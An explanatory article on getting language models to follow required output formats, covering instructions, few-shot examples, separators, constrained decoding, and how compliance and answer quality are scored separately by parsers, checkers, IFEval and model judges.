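# Prompting Language Models for a Required Output Format: Instructions, Examples, Separators and Compliance

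## What a format constraint is and how a prompt can state it

A format constraint is a requirement on the structure or length of a language model's output, or on the marks that separate its parts, but not on its content. People put these constraints in the prompt, the text they give the model to work from, mostly because another program has to read the output. For example, a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints might need each output to contain a two-sentence summary, then the string `###`, then one of four categories.

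An output complies if it satisfies the format constraint, and the compliance rate is the share of outputs that comply. Content quality is how correct or good the answer is, regardless of its format. An output may comply but name the wrong category, or give the correct answer in a format that no program can read. Requiring a format may also affect the answer. The format penalty is content quality under free-form output minus content quality under the required format, so a positive value means that the answers were worse under the required format.

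### How a model writes, and what reads it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the prompt "Once upon a time," to show how much the rule for picking matters. Always taking the most probable token leads to a young girl in a small village, while a looser random choice can lead to rivers that run backwards. With random choice, the same prompt may produce output that follows the required format on one run and violates it on the next, so compliance is best thought of as a rate across runs.

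This procedure does not reserve a place for a separator or stop the text after its second sentence. The string `###` appears only if the prompt and the model's training make it probable at the right point. The same is true of JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that an unconstrained model can produce a curly brace at any step, including steps where a brace makes the JSON invalid.

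A human reader can understand an answer that departs slightly from the requested format, but a parser, the program that extracts the answer from the output, usually can't process it. Google's *Structured output support for the Prompt API* (2025) describes a developer who asks for just "true" or "false" and a model that replies "Certainly, the answer is: true." A program that compares the whole reply with the word "true" finds no match. The reply is a parse failure, an output from which the parser extracts no answer, whether or not it contains a correct one.

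*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 people who built prompts at one large technology company in fall 2023, over half of them software engineers. Respondents who wanted only a label such as "Positive" worried that an explanation after it would interfere with the code that processed the output. Some requested several outputs and checked them until they found a valid one, and others wrote clean-up code they would rather not have to maintain. The results describe what professionals need from a model better than what casual users need.

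### Kinds of format constraint

Most format constraints fall into a few kinds, and a single prompt often combines several of them.

| Kind | What it fixes | Example instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of sentences, words, characters or items | Write exactly two sentences. |
| Separator | A fixed string between two parts | After the summary, write `###`. |
| Wrapping | An opening and a closing mark around the final answer | Put the category between `[[` and `]]`. |
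| List | How items follow one another | Put each problem on its own line, after a hyphen. |
| Structured data | Named fields in a syntax such as JSON or XML | Reply with a JSON object with the keys `summary` and `category`. |
| Closed label set | The only strings allowed as an answer | Choose one of: Billing, Delivery, Product, Service. |

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, respondents submitted 134 use cases, some of which fell into more than one category. About 26% involved a template or markup, such as Markdown or a bulleted list, 24% a choice from predefined options, 16% valid JSON, and 16% a target length. Most respondents expected exact compliance with all of these except length, for which an approximate match was enough. The complaint task's requirement of "exactly two sentences" is therefore stricter than the usual length request, but some tasks do have hard limits. One respondent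 needed a video title of at most 100 characters for it to be valid.

The kinds of format constraint can overlap. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 formats into multiple-choice answers, wrapping, lists and mappings (the paper's term for structures like JSON). One of its four list formats puts the string `[SEP]` between items, so it is both a list and a use of separators. Wrapping puts a mark on each side of the answer so that a program can find it within the text when a model reasons at length before answering.

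*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much finer catalogue, with 66 formatting features in eight categories, from sentence counts and section dividers to tables and sign-offs. It draws the features from answers that models gave without any formatting instructions, and it states each one both as a requirement and as a prohibition. The design is based on the observation that an instruction may or may not ask a model to change what it would have done anyway. A ban on bullet points changes nothing if the model was about to write prose. In the complaint task, a model asked for a short summary would probably write sentences unprompted, but it would have no reason to end with `### Billing`.

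A closed label set limits the output to a fixed list of labels, such as four words it may end in. An output that ends in any of the four meets the format constraint, and whether it ends in the right one is a matter of content quality.

Separators can appear in the prompt or in the output. A separator in the prompt helps the model tell the parts of its input apart, for instance where the instruction ends and the complaint begins. The prompt writer types it, and no parser checks for it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put one or two line breaks between the examples in their prompts for this purpose. The model has to produce a separator in the output, and a program can check for it. One of the constraints in *IFHierBench* (2026), a test of instruction following, requires a response in a given number of sections, each beginning with a fixed string.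 If the prompt for the complaint task also used `###` to mark off the complaint, the same string would serve both purposes, and using a different mark for one of them would avoid that confusion.

### Describing, showing and enforcing a format

The simplest way to get a format is to describe it. A zero-shot prompt gives instructions but no worked examples. The description can be very short. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) added one clause per format to an ordinary question, such as "Reply with your answer inside square brackets only, like [answer]." The complaint task needs a slightly longer description.

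```text
Summarise the customer complaint below in exactly two sentences.
After the second sentence, write ### and then one category from
this list: Billing, Delivery, Product, Service.
Write nothing else.
```

Complaint: You charged my card twice for one kettle. The kettle
came on time and works well, but I want the second payment back.
```

An author can also show the format. A few-shot prompt includes one or more worked examples, each an input with its desired output.

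```text
Summarise each customer complaint in exactly two sentences, then
write ### and one category: Billing, Delivery, Product, Service.

Complaint: My parcel was due on Monday and it is now Friday. The
tracking page has not changed since Tuesday.
Output: The customer's parcel is four days late. The tracking page
has shown no change since Tuesday. ### Delivery

Complaint: The zip on my new coat broke the first time I used it.
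I would like a replacement.
Output: The zip on the customer's new coat broke on first use. The
customer wants a replacement. ### Product

Complaint: You charged my card twice for one kettle. The kettle
came on time and works well, but I want the second payment back.
Output:
```

The prompt stops right after the last "Output:", where the most likely continuation is a third output in the same shape as the first two. The blank lines and the labels "Complaint:" and "Output:" are separators in the prompt. The examples also settle details that the instruction leaves open, such as keeping `###` on the same line as the summary and putting no full stop after the category. Brown and colleagues noted that such details can be hard to convey in words alone. They gave the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which may leave even a human unsure which columns to include.

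Both prompts only make the desired shape more probable. The third way, constrained decoding, acts on the choice of tokens directly by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. (A schema is a formal description of which fields the data must contain and what may go in them.) Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the model assigns to token $v$ at step $t$, and $M_t$ for the set of tokens that can legally come next. The software then samples from

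$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(v)}{\sum_{u \in M_t} p_t(u)} & \text{if } v \in M_t, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, and all other tokens get a probability of zero. The set $M_t$ changes as the text grows. In the complaint task, once the output has reached `###`, the set would contain only tokens that begin or continue one of the four category names. The two-sentence limit is harder to write as a grammar, because a rule that counts full stops would also count the decimal point in a price such as 4.50.

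Constrained decoding requires control over the software that runs the model, or a provider that offers it as a feature. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* lists it as generally available for the company's current models and warns that careful prompting alone can still leave invalid JSON or missing fields. The user supplies a JSON schema, so the output of the complaint task would have to be an object with a `summary` field and a `category` field limited to four values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which documents a similar feature, promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside the permitted set, a guarantee that asking for JSON in the prompt does not provide.

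According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the guarantee covers only the form of a completed output, so generation may still never end properly and the content may still be wrong. In OpenAI's version, an output can also fail to match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or the text reaches its maximum length before it is complete.

### From worked examples to plain instructions

Few-shot prompting became common with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues presented in 2020. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and did no further training. In the LAMBADA test, the model must supply the last word of a passage. The examples conveyed a format constraint that the passage alone did not, which is that the answer must be exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with many, although the prompt layout also differed.

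Instruction training then made zero-shot requests workable. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. For classification tasks they listed the permitted labels in the prompt, since a model left to guess the wording may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". The complaint prompt names its four categories for the same reason. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings. Human raters preferred the largest one 71% of the time when comparing it with few-shot GPT-3, and the trained models more often followed explicit limits such as "Write your answer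 in 2 paragraphs or less."

### One compliant output and three failures

Either prompt for the kettle complaint might yield this output, which satisfies every part of the constraint and names the right category:

```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants the second payment
back. The kettle arrived on time and works well. ### Billing
```

Suppose that the company's parser splits each output at `###` and reads whatever follows as the category. The first failure has three sentences:

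```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle. The kettle arrived on time
and works well. The customer wants the second payment back. ### Billing
```

The output breaks the length constraint, but the parser still extracts "Billing". Nobody will notice the extra sentence unless other code counts sentences or the summary overflows its space on the screen.

In the second failure the separator is missing:

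```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants the second payment
back. The kettle arrived on time and works well. Billing
```

Here the parser finds nothing to split on and returns no category, although the output contains the correct one. A more lenient parser that took the last word of the output would recover it. The output would still not comply with the format, but it would no longer count as a parse failure, so the number of parse failures depends on the parser as well as the model.

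The third output has the correct format and the wrong category:

```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants the second payment
back. The kettle arrived on time and works well. ### Delivery
```

Do and colleagues show the same split with ChatGPT on a multiple-choice question. In one format the model found the right answer but failed to put only that answer in bold, and in another it followed the format but got the answer wrong. Of the three failures, the wrong category is likely to harm the company most. A missing separator raises an error, whereas "Delivery" passes every format check and sends a billing complaint to the wrong department. Constrained decoding would also allow "Delivery", because it is one of the four permitted words. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that JSON output can likewise conform to its schema and still be false.

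## Measuring compliance and content quality separately

If the complaint company counts an output as correct only when its parser returns the right category, a missing separator and a wrong category both score zero. The company needs a better prompt or a more lenient parser to fix missing separators, but better classification to fix wrong categories. It must therefore record compliance and correctness separately for every output.

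### Four scores for one set of outputs

Do and colleagues define scores that keep the two apart. Take $n$ outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$ that a model wrote under a format constraint $C$, with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $F_C(\hat{y}_i)$ equal 1 if output $i$ complies and 0 if it does not. The format instruction-following score, FI, is the compliance rate as a percentage:

$$FI = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_C(\hat{y}_i).$$

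The systematic evaluation score, SysE, gives credit only to outputs that comply and are also correct. Here $\mathrm{Ext}_C$ is the rule that extracts the answer, and $E$ is the task's own measure, such as 1 for a correct category and 0 for a wrong one:

$$SysE = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(y_i, \mathrm{Ext}_C(\hat{y}_i)\big)\, F_C(\hat{y}_i).$$

The true evaluation score, TrueE, ignores compliance. It assumes a perfect extractor, $\mathrm{Oracle}_C$, that finds the final answer in any output, however badly formatted:

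$$TrueE = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(y_i, \mathrm{Oracle}_C(\hat{y}_i)\big).$$

No such extractor exists, so measuring TrueE usually takes human readers or a specially trained model, and both are expensive. Do and colleagues therefore estimate it from the other two scores:

$$EstTrueE = \begin{cases} SysE \cdot \dfrac{100}{FI} & \text{if } FI \neq 0, \\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

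This amounts to the accuracy of the compliant outputs alone.

Suppose the company runs its prompt on 200 complaints. A program finds 150 compliant outputs, and 120 of those name the right category. Someone then reads the other 50 and finds the right category in 20 of them.

| | Right category | Wrong or no category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Non-compliant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
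| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Of the 200 outputs, 150 follow the required format, so FI is 75%. SysE is 60%, because 120 outputs are both compliant and correct. Dividing SysE by FI gives an EstTrueE of 80%, but 140 outputs are correct regardless of format, so TrueE is 70%. If the company's software discards every non-compliant output, SysE describes its service. TrueE is more useful for choosing between two models on their ability to classify complaints.

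When the measure runs from 0 to 1, SysE cannot exceed FI, because only compliant outputs earn credit. If a published accuracy is higher than the compliance rate, the scorer must have given credit to some non-compliant outputs.

### When the estimate fails

The estimate in the example is ten points too high because the non-compliant outputs were worse than the compliant ones. Write $f$ for the compliance rate as a fraction, $a_c$ for the accuracy of the compliant outputs and $a_n$ for the accuracy of the rest. TrueE is then $f a_c + (1-f)a_n$ and EstTrueE is $a_c$, so the error is

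$$EstTrueE - TrueE = (1-f)(a_c - a_n).$$

In the example, the error is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 0.10. The error is small if nearly every output complies, or if the non-compliant outputs are about as accurate as the compliant ones.

The second condition is doubtful, because format failures tend to cluster on hard questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a text pattern failed to extract an answer from the outputs of many open models on six tests. For Llama-3 8B, the failure rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. For Ministral-3 8B, the rates were 0.0% and 25.0%. These are differences between tests, but if the same happens within a test, the compliant outputs come disproportionately from easy questions and EstTrueE makes the model look better than it is. The error can also go the other way, for instance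 if a model breaks the format by reasoning at length and that reasoning improves its answers.

Do and colleagues provide a test of whether an estimate is reliable. With FI as a fraction, it requires

$$FI \geq \frac{1}{1 + n\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{t\,s}\right)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable margin of error, $s$ is the standard deviation of the compliant outputs' scores and $t$ is a critical value from the t-distribution. They set the margin at five points and the significance level at 5%, and 78.3% of their own estimates passed. The complaint example passes too. Its $s$ is about 0.40 and its $t$ about 1.98, which puts the threshold near 56%, well below the actual 75%. The same mathematics implies a margin of error of about three points, yet the estimate is off by ten.

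The proof relies on the compliant outputs being a random sample of all the outputs, which they are not in the example. Collecting more data does not help, because with 20,000 outputs in the same proportions, the threshold would fall to about 1% but the error would still be ten points.

The test is also unreliable when very few outputs comply. If only two do and both are correct, $s$ is zero, so the threshold is zero and the estimate of 100% passes. Some of Do and colleagues' estimates rest on nearly as few compliant outputs, so we can learn little from them about the model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they asked Mistral 7B to put its answer in triple quotation marks. It complied 0.03% of the time and its EstTrueE was 100%. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it complied 0.12% of the time and its EstTrueE was 8.33%.

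Reporting a range is safer. TrueE must lie between SysE and SysE plus the share of non-compliant outputs, which is 60% to 85% in the example. This requires no assumption about the 50 failures. Reading a random sample of them would narrow the range, and reading all 50 would give the exact figure.

Evaluators who drop malformed outputs make the same assumption as EstTrueE, often without saying so. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests how consistently models judge the risk of bias in medical studies. Its software retries any response that is not valid JSON with permitted answer codes, and the reported scores cover only the responses it eventually parsed, which came from 626 trials for GPT 5.1 and 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving out malformed responses suits the paper's aim of showing that some models' near-zero consistency was not a formatting problem. But Gemini's score omits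 at least 72 trials that GPT 5.1's includes, and these may have been harder than average.

### Rule-based checkers

All of these scores depend on a program that decides whether an output complies. For a wrapping format, the short program that Do and colleagues use requires exactly two marks, one opening and one closing. It then checks that the text between them has the right type, such as one of the letters A to D. An output that wraps its answer twice therefore fails, even if both copies are correct.

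The complaint task needs a similar checker. It also needs a separate function to look for an answer in outputs that fail the check:

```python
LABELS = {"Billing", "Delivery", "Product", "Service"}

def complies(output):
    parts = output.strip().split("###")
    return len(parts) == 2 and parts[1].strip() in LABELS

def extract(output):
    found = [label for label in LABELS if label in output]
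    return found[0] if len(found) == 1 else None
```

`complies` gives FI, except for the two-sentence rule, which takes more work to check. `extract` is a rough substitute for the perfect extractor. For the kettle output with the missing separator, `complies` returns false and `extract` returns "Billing", so the company can record a format failure and a correct answer. But `extract` can also fail. If an output mentioned "Product" in the summary and ended in "Billing", it would return nothing, and someone would have to read the output.

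*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of whether models abstain when every option is wrong, uses a similar pair of parsers. Its strict parser accepts only the exact requested form, such as "Answer: A". Its robust parser allows small variations in the words around the answer, but the answer must still be a listed option or "ABSTAIN". The main results use the robust parser so that trivial differences in wording don't count as wrong answers. The strict parser is used to show how much the results depend on the choice of parser.

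A loose extraction rule can do more harm than a strict one. In *TriEval* (2026), which tests models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, Claude Haiku scored 0% on questions that it had answered correctly. The prompt asked for a single letter, but Haiku also wrote an explanation. The published code converts the reply to capitals and takes the first letter it finds, so it would extract "T" from a reply that began "The answer is A". This is worse than a parse failure because the program continues with the wrong value.

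Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such programs, at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. Settings also affect the acceptance rate, which ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations tested on the same set of equivalent answers. Checkers do sometimes accept wrong answers, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A surprisingly low score from a rule-based checker is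 therefore more suspect than a high one.

### IFEval's strict and loose scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test that measures compliance using only a program. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing at least a given number of sentences, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Language models helped filter and rephrase the prompts, which the researchers then checked one by one.

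The strict score applies each check to the response as the model wrote it, which produces some false failures. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks make the check fail. The loose score therefore applies the check to eight versions of the response and passes it if any version passes. These are the original and the seven versions produced by applying three edits alone and in every combination. The edits remove Markdown's asterisks, the first line (in case it is an opening such as "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (in case it is a closing such as "Hope it helps.").

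Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also creates false passes, since a response that breaks a word limit may meet it once the check removes a line. In the complaint task, if a model puts an unwanted third sentence on its own line at the top, the loose check deletes it and counts two sentences, but the company's screen still shows all three. Loose scoring is useful for judging a model's general ability to follow instructions, but the strict score is the relevant one for software that will use the output exactly as it arrives.

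IFEval also reports each score at two levels. The instruction-level score is the share of instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts where it followed all of them. The complaint prompt contains at least three instructions: write two sentences, add the separator and end with a listed category. An output that breaks only one of these three scores two out of three at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. In November 2023, GPT-4's strict scores were 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt. Loose scoring raised them to 85.4% and 79.3%, so for GPT-4 the choice of level affected the score more than the choice between strict and loose. These figures are far too old to indicate how current models perform.

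Some checks contain mistakes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the checking function could count only the letters a to z, so no response could pass. Another prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence word for word, commas included, and also to avoid commas. The paper reports only a small number of flawed cases, which were repaired, but anyone who writes a checker for `###` could make the first mistake. Running the checker on a few outputs that a person has marked as compliant would expose that mistake.

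IFEval does not measure content quality, so a lower-case poem passes the lower-case check even if it is gibberish. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of open Arabic-centred models, uses a modified version that gives a response zero if it is incoherent, heavily repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it follows the instructions. This is reasonable for ranking chat models, but it mixes some content quality into the compliance score, so a low score can reflect either a failure to follow instructions or poor content.

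Later tests have extended the approach. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of constraint and a checking function for each. It also uses FollowBench, which relies on another language model to judge whether responses meet constraints on style and situation that no simple program can verify.

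### Model judges

A model judge reads the question, the output and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can find an answer that a fixed pattern misses, which matters most when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) runs several extraction methods on the same output from a reasoning model. One method picks up an answer from the middle of the reasoning and misses the final answer because its formatting is unexpected. Another takes the letter "C" from the text of an option as the answer. The model's score depends partly on which extraction method the evaluator chose.

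*MedVision* (2025), a test of measurements on medical images, shows how to add a judge without losing the compliance rate. Its rule-based parser accepts only answers inside a given pair of tags. It rejected between 7.8% and 21.0% of responses, depending on the task, and most of the rejected ones contained a complete answer in some other form. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, then located the stated answer in each response. Its answers were used only where the parser had failed, so it could add answers but never overwrite one. Each response falls into one of four groups: an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no stated answer, or undetermined. The compliance rate is the share of responses in the first group, and the recovered answers in the second can still be scored.

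*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) also measures compliance before repairing the outputs. When models extracted data one scientific paper at a time, 65% of the outputs from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model were broken, mostly because they used a field name such as "result" where the prompt required "answers". The rate for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model was 42%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 complied every time. The paper reports that these differences in compliance did not track the quality of the extracted data. The main results were measured after repair, so only the separate compliance figures show how much repair each model needed.

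A judge model's compliance with its own output format is weak evidence of how accurately it reads responses. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited one judge over 486,620 grading calls on cybersecurity questions. The judge returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of calls. It extracted an answer 99.98% of the time on multiple-choice questions but only 97.87% of the time on open-ended ones, because the evaluated models sometimes named several candidates without settling on one. Some of the missing answers are therefore probably due to those models rather than the judge.

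### Near-perfect compliance with no correct answers

A model's compliance with a required format can be almost unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to answer questions that require facts from several documents. Their method, CRAFT, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that earn more reward. One part of the reward is for including all the required tags in the right order, another is for a correct answer, and a third comes from a model judge that checks whether the reasoning is coherent and supported by the documents.

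One template required a reasoning field and then an answer field. Before training on it, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, complied about 1% of the time. Its exact-match score, the share of answers identical to a reference answer apart from details such as case and punctuation, was between 0.39% and 4.85% on three sets of questions. After training, the model complied 99.5% of the time on average across the three sets, but its exact-match score fell to 0.00% on all of them.

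An overly strict scorer does not explain the zero. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with another template on only about 11% of questions in HotpotQA, one of the three sets, but still scored 53.4%. It could score that high only if the scorer also accepted answers from non-compliant outputs, so the scorer was closer to TrueE than to SysE. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored only 2% to 4% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

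The model judge would not have revealed the problem either, because it rated 85% to 92% of these outputs faithful. It checked for consistency and support, which an output can have without answering the question. The model's size does not fully explain the problem, since training brought the same small model to 100% compliance and 23.9% to 36.7% exact match when the template asked only for an answer.

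### One model, two parsers

A parser can also make a capable model look incapable. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports a large case of this, although the paper's printed code and example do not fit its explanation.

Five models were asked to sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology and to reply with only the category name. Each model was tested with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 worked examples. The software always chose the most probable token and stopped each output at 20 tokens. Performance was measured by macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the four categories' F1 scores, with 1 being perfect. Each category's F1 combines precision, the share of articles given the label that belong in the category, with recall, the share of articles belonging in the category that received the label.

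| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (second parser) | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

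No single number of examples was best for every model. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini never produced a parse failure, and adding examples changed their scores too little to distinguish from chance with 200 articles. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one example but collapsed again with eight. The other two Llama models did best with no examples. These results come from one dataset and one fixed choice of examples, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

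Dwivedi and Soni attribute Llama 3.1 8B's poor zero-shot score to format, arguing that the model could classify the articles but needed an example to show how to reply. That is plausible, but readers can't check it because the table of parse failures covers only Llama 3.3 70B. They also suggest that eight examples overwhelmed the smaller model's context capacity, which seems unlikely because eight short news items take up very little of its context window.

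The most striking result concerns Llama 3.3 70B, which they scored with two parsers.

| Examples | Parse failures, first parser | Parse failures, second parser | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
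| 8 | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five examples, the model scored 0.256 under the first parser and 0.785 under the second. According to the paper, the scores differed because examples made the model wordier and the first parser could not find a label inside a sentence. One such output describes an article about diplomacy and ends "I would classify this as: **World**."

The first parser in the printed code checks whether each of the four labels occurs anywhere in the output, ignoring case. The quoted sentence contains "World" and none of the other labels, so the parser should return "World". Dwivedi and Soni blame the colon and the asterisks for preventing an exact match, but this parser does not require one.

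The quoted output is also too long for a limit of 20 tokens. "World" is its twentieth word, and the punctuation before it takes more tokens. Under that limit, the output would have stopped before the label, and neither parser could have found it.

The printed second parser is also too similar to the first to explain the gap. The only extra labels it can find are other spellings of the science category, such as "Science & Technology". With five examples, it recovered 148 of the 152 failures. Only 51 of the 200 articles belong to the science category, so if all 148 were spellings of that label, at least 97 would be wrong and an F1 of 0.785 would be impossible.

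The most likely explanation is that the first set of scores came from different code than the code in the paper. An exact-match parser would fail in the way Dwivedi and Soni describe. Two scoring procedures gave very different results for one model, but the paper doesn't establish why, and the second set of scores also deserves some caution. The raw outputs behind the 152 failures would show the cause. Dwivedi and Soni recommend keeping a sample of raw outputs and reporting the parse failure rate beside F1, and their own case supports both practices.

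### Rigid scoring and sensitivity to prompts

Scoring rules may also explain part of why many studies have found that rewording a prompt changes a model's accuracy considerably. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the questions from six tests in 12 wordings, and compared conventional scoring rules with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

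On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 wordings under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of models was also more stable under the judge. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under two wordings and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

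For the three multiple-choice tests, though, the conventional rule compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options and took the highest, without parsing any text that the model wrote. The most dramatic results therefore show that this kind of probability scoring is fragile, and are weaker evidence about programs that extract answers from text. They also rest on only four models, because this rule was used only for the open models. On the other two multiple-choice tests, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.42 to 0.74 and from 0.15 to 0.50 with the judge, so a good deal of instability remained.

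Two of the tests did involve written answers and a conventional rule. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule extracts the final expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The correlation was 0.96 with both the rule and the judge, so a carefully built rule can be as stable as a judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the rule counts overlapping words and gives "Fifty years" half credit when the reference is "50 years". Using the judge raised the correlation to 0.87, from 0.59 according to the paper's table or 0.40 according to its text. The judge also agreed least with human readers on this test. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.67, compared with 0.92 for all six tests together.

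Another printed figure must be wrong. The paper reports a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005 for Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, but 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

Several of the 12 multiple-choice wordings asked for a specific reply, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The judge was instructed to ignore any explanation and compare only the final answer with the reference, so it gave full credit to a right answer in the wrong format. Its stable scores estimate TrueE. A program that needed that exact sentence could still have failed on some wordings and worked on others.

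Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Human readers marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 wordings. The wording changed whether the model was right on 24 questions, while its answers to the other 26 were always right or always wrong.

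## Stating the format in words alone

Hua and colleagues found that much of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording disappears when a lenient judge scores the output. That doesn't help someone whose program accepts only the required format. Under such a strict check, two instructions with the same meaning can produce very different compliance rates.

### One word limit in twelve wordings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, measured this effect with a test suite called WISE. It has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They tested thirteen models from seven companies, accessed in June 2026. They ran every request three times with each wording of the length rule and changed nothing else between conditions. A program counted every visible word, including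 any heading or opening remark.

The main results cover eleven models. Zhan and colleagues left out two Gemini models that wrote about three words whatever the required length, because they could not rule out a fault in the software that collected the outputs. They also ran a control on nine models with two more positive wordings, one longer and one with the number at the end.

The table combines the three sets of wordings and lists them by how far each scored below the baseline, "Answer using exactly N words". The baseline scored 49.5% and 49.2% in two runs on the eleven models, and 54.9% on the nine.

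| Instruction | Compliance | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. (nine models) | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | −10.4 |
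| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. (nine models) | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% | −30.5 |

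Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, the position of the number, negation and sentence structure act together. Negative wording alone does not explain the differences. The double negative at the top did as well as the plain instruction, and the first two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. A positive sentence ending in the number lost 18 points, nearly as much as "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

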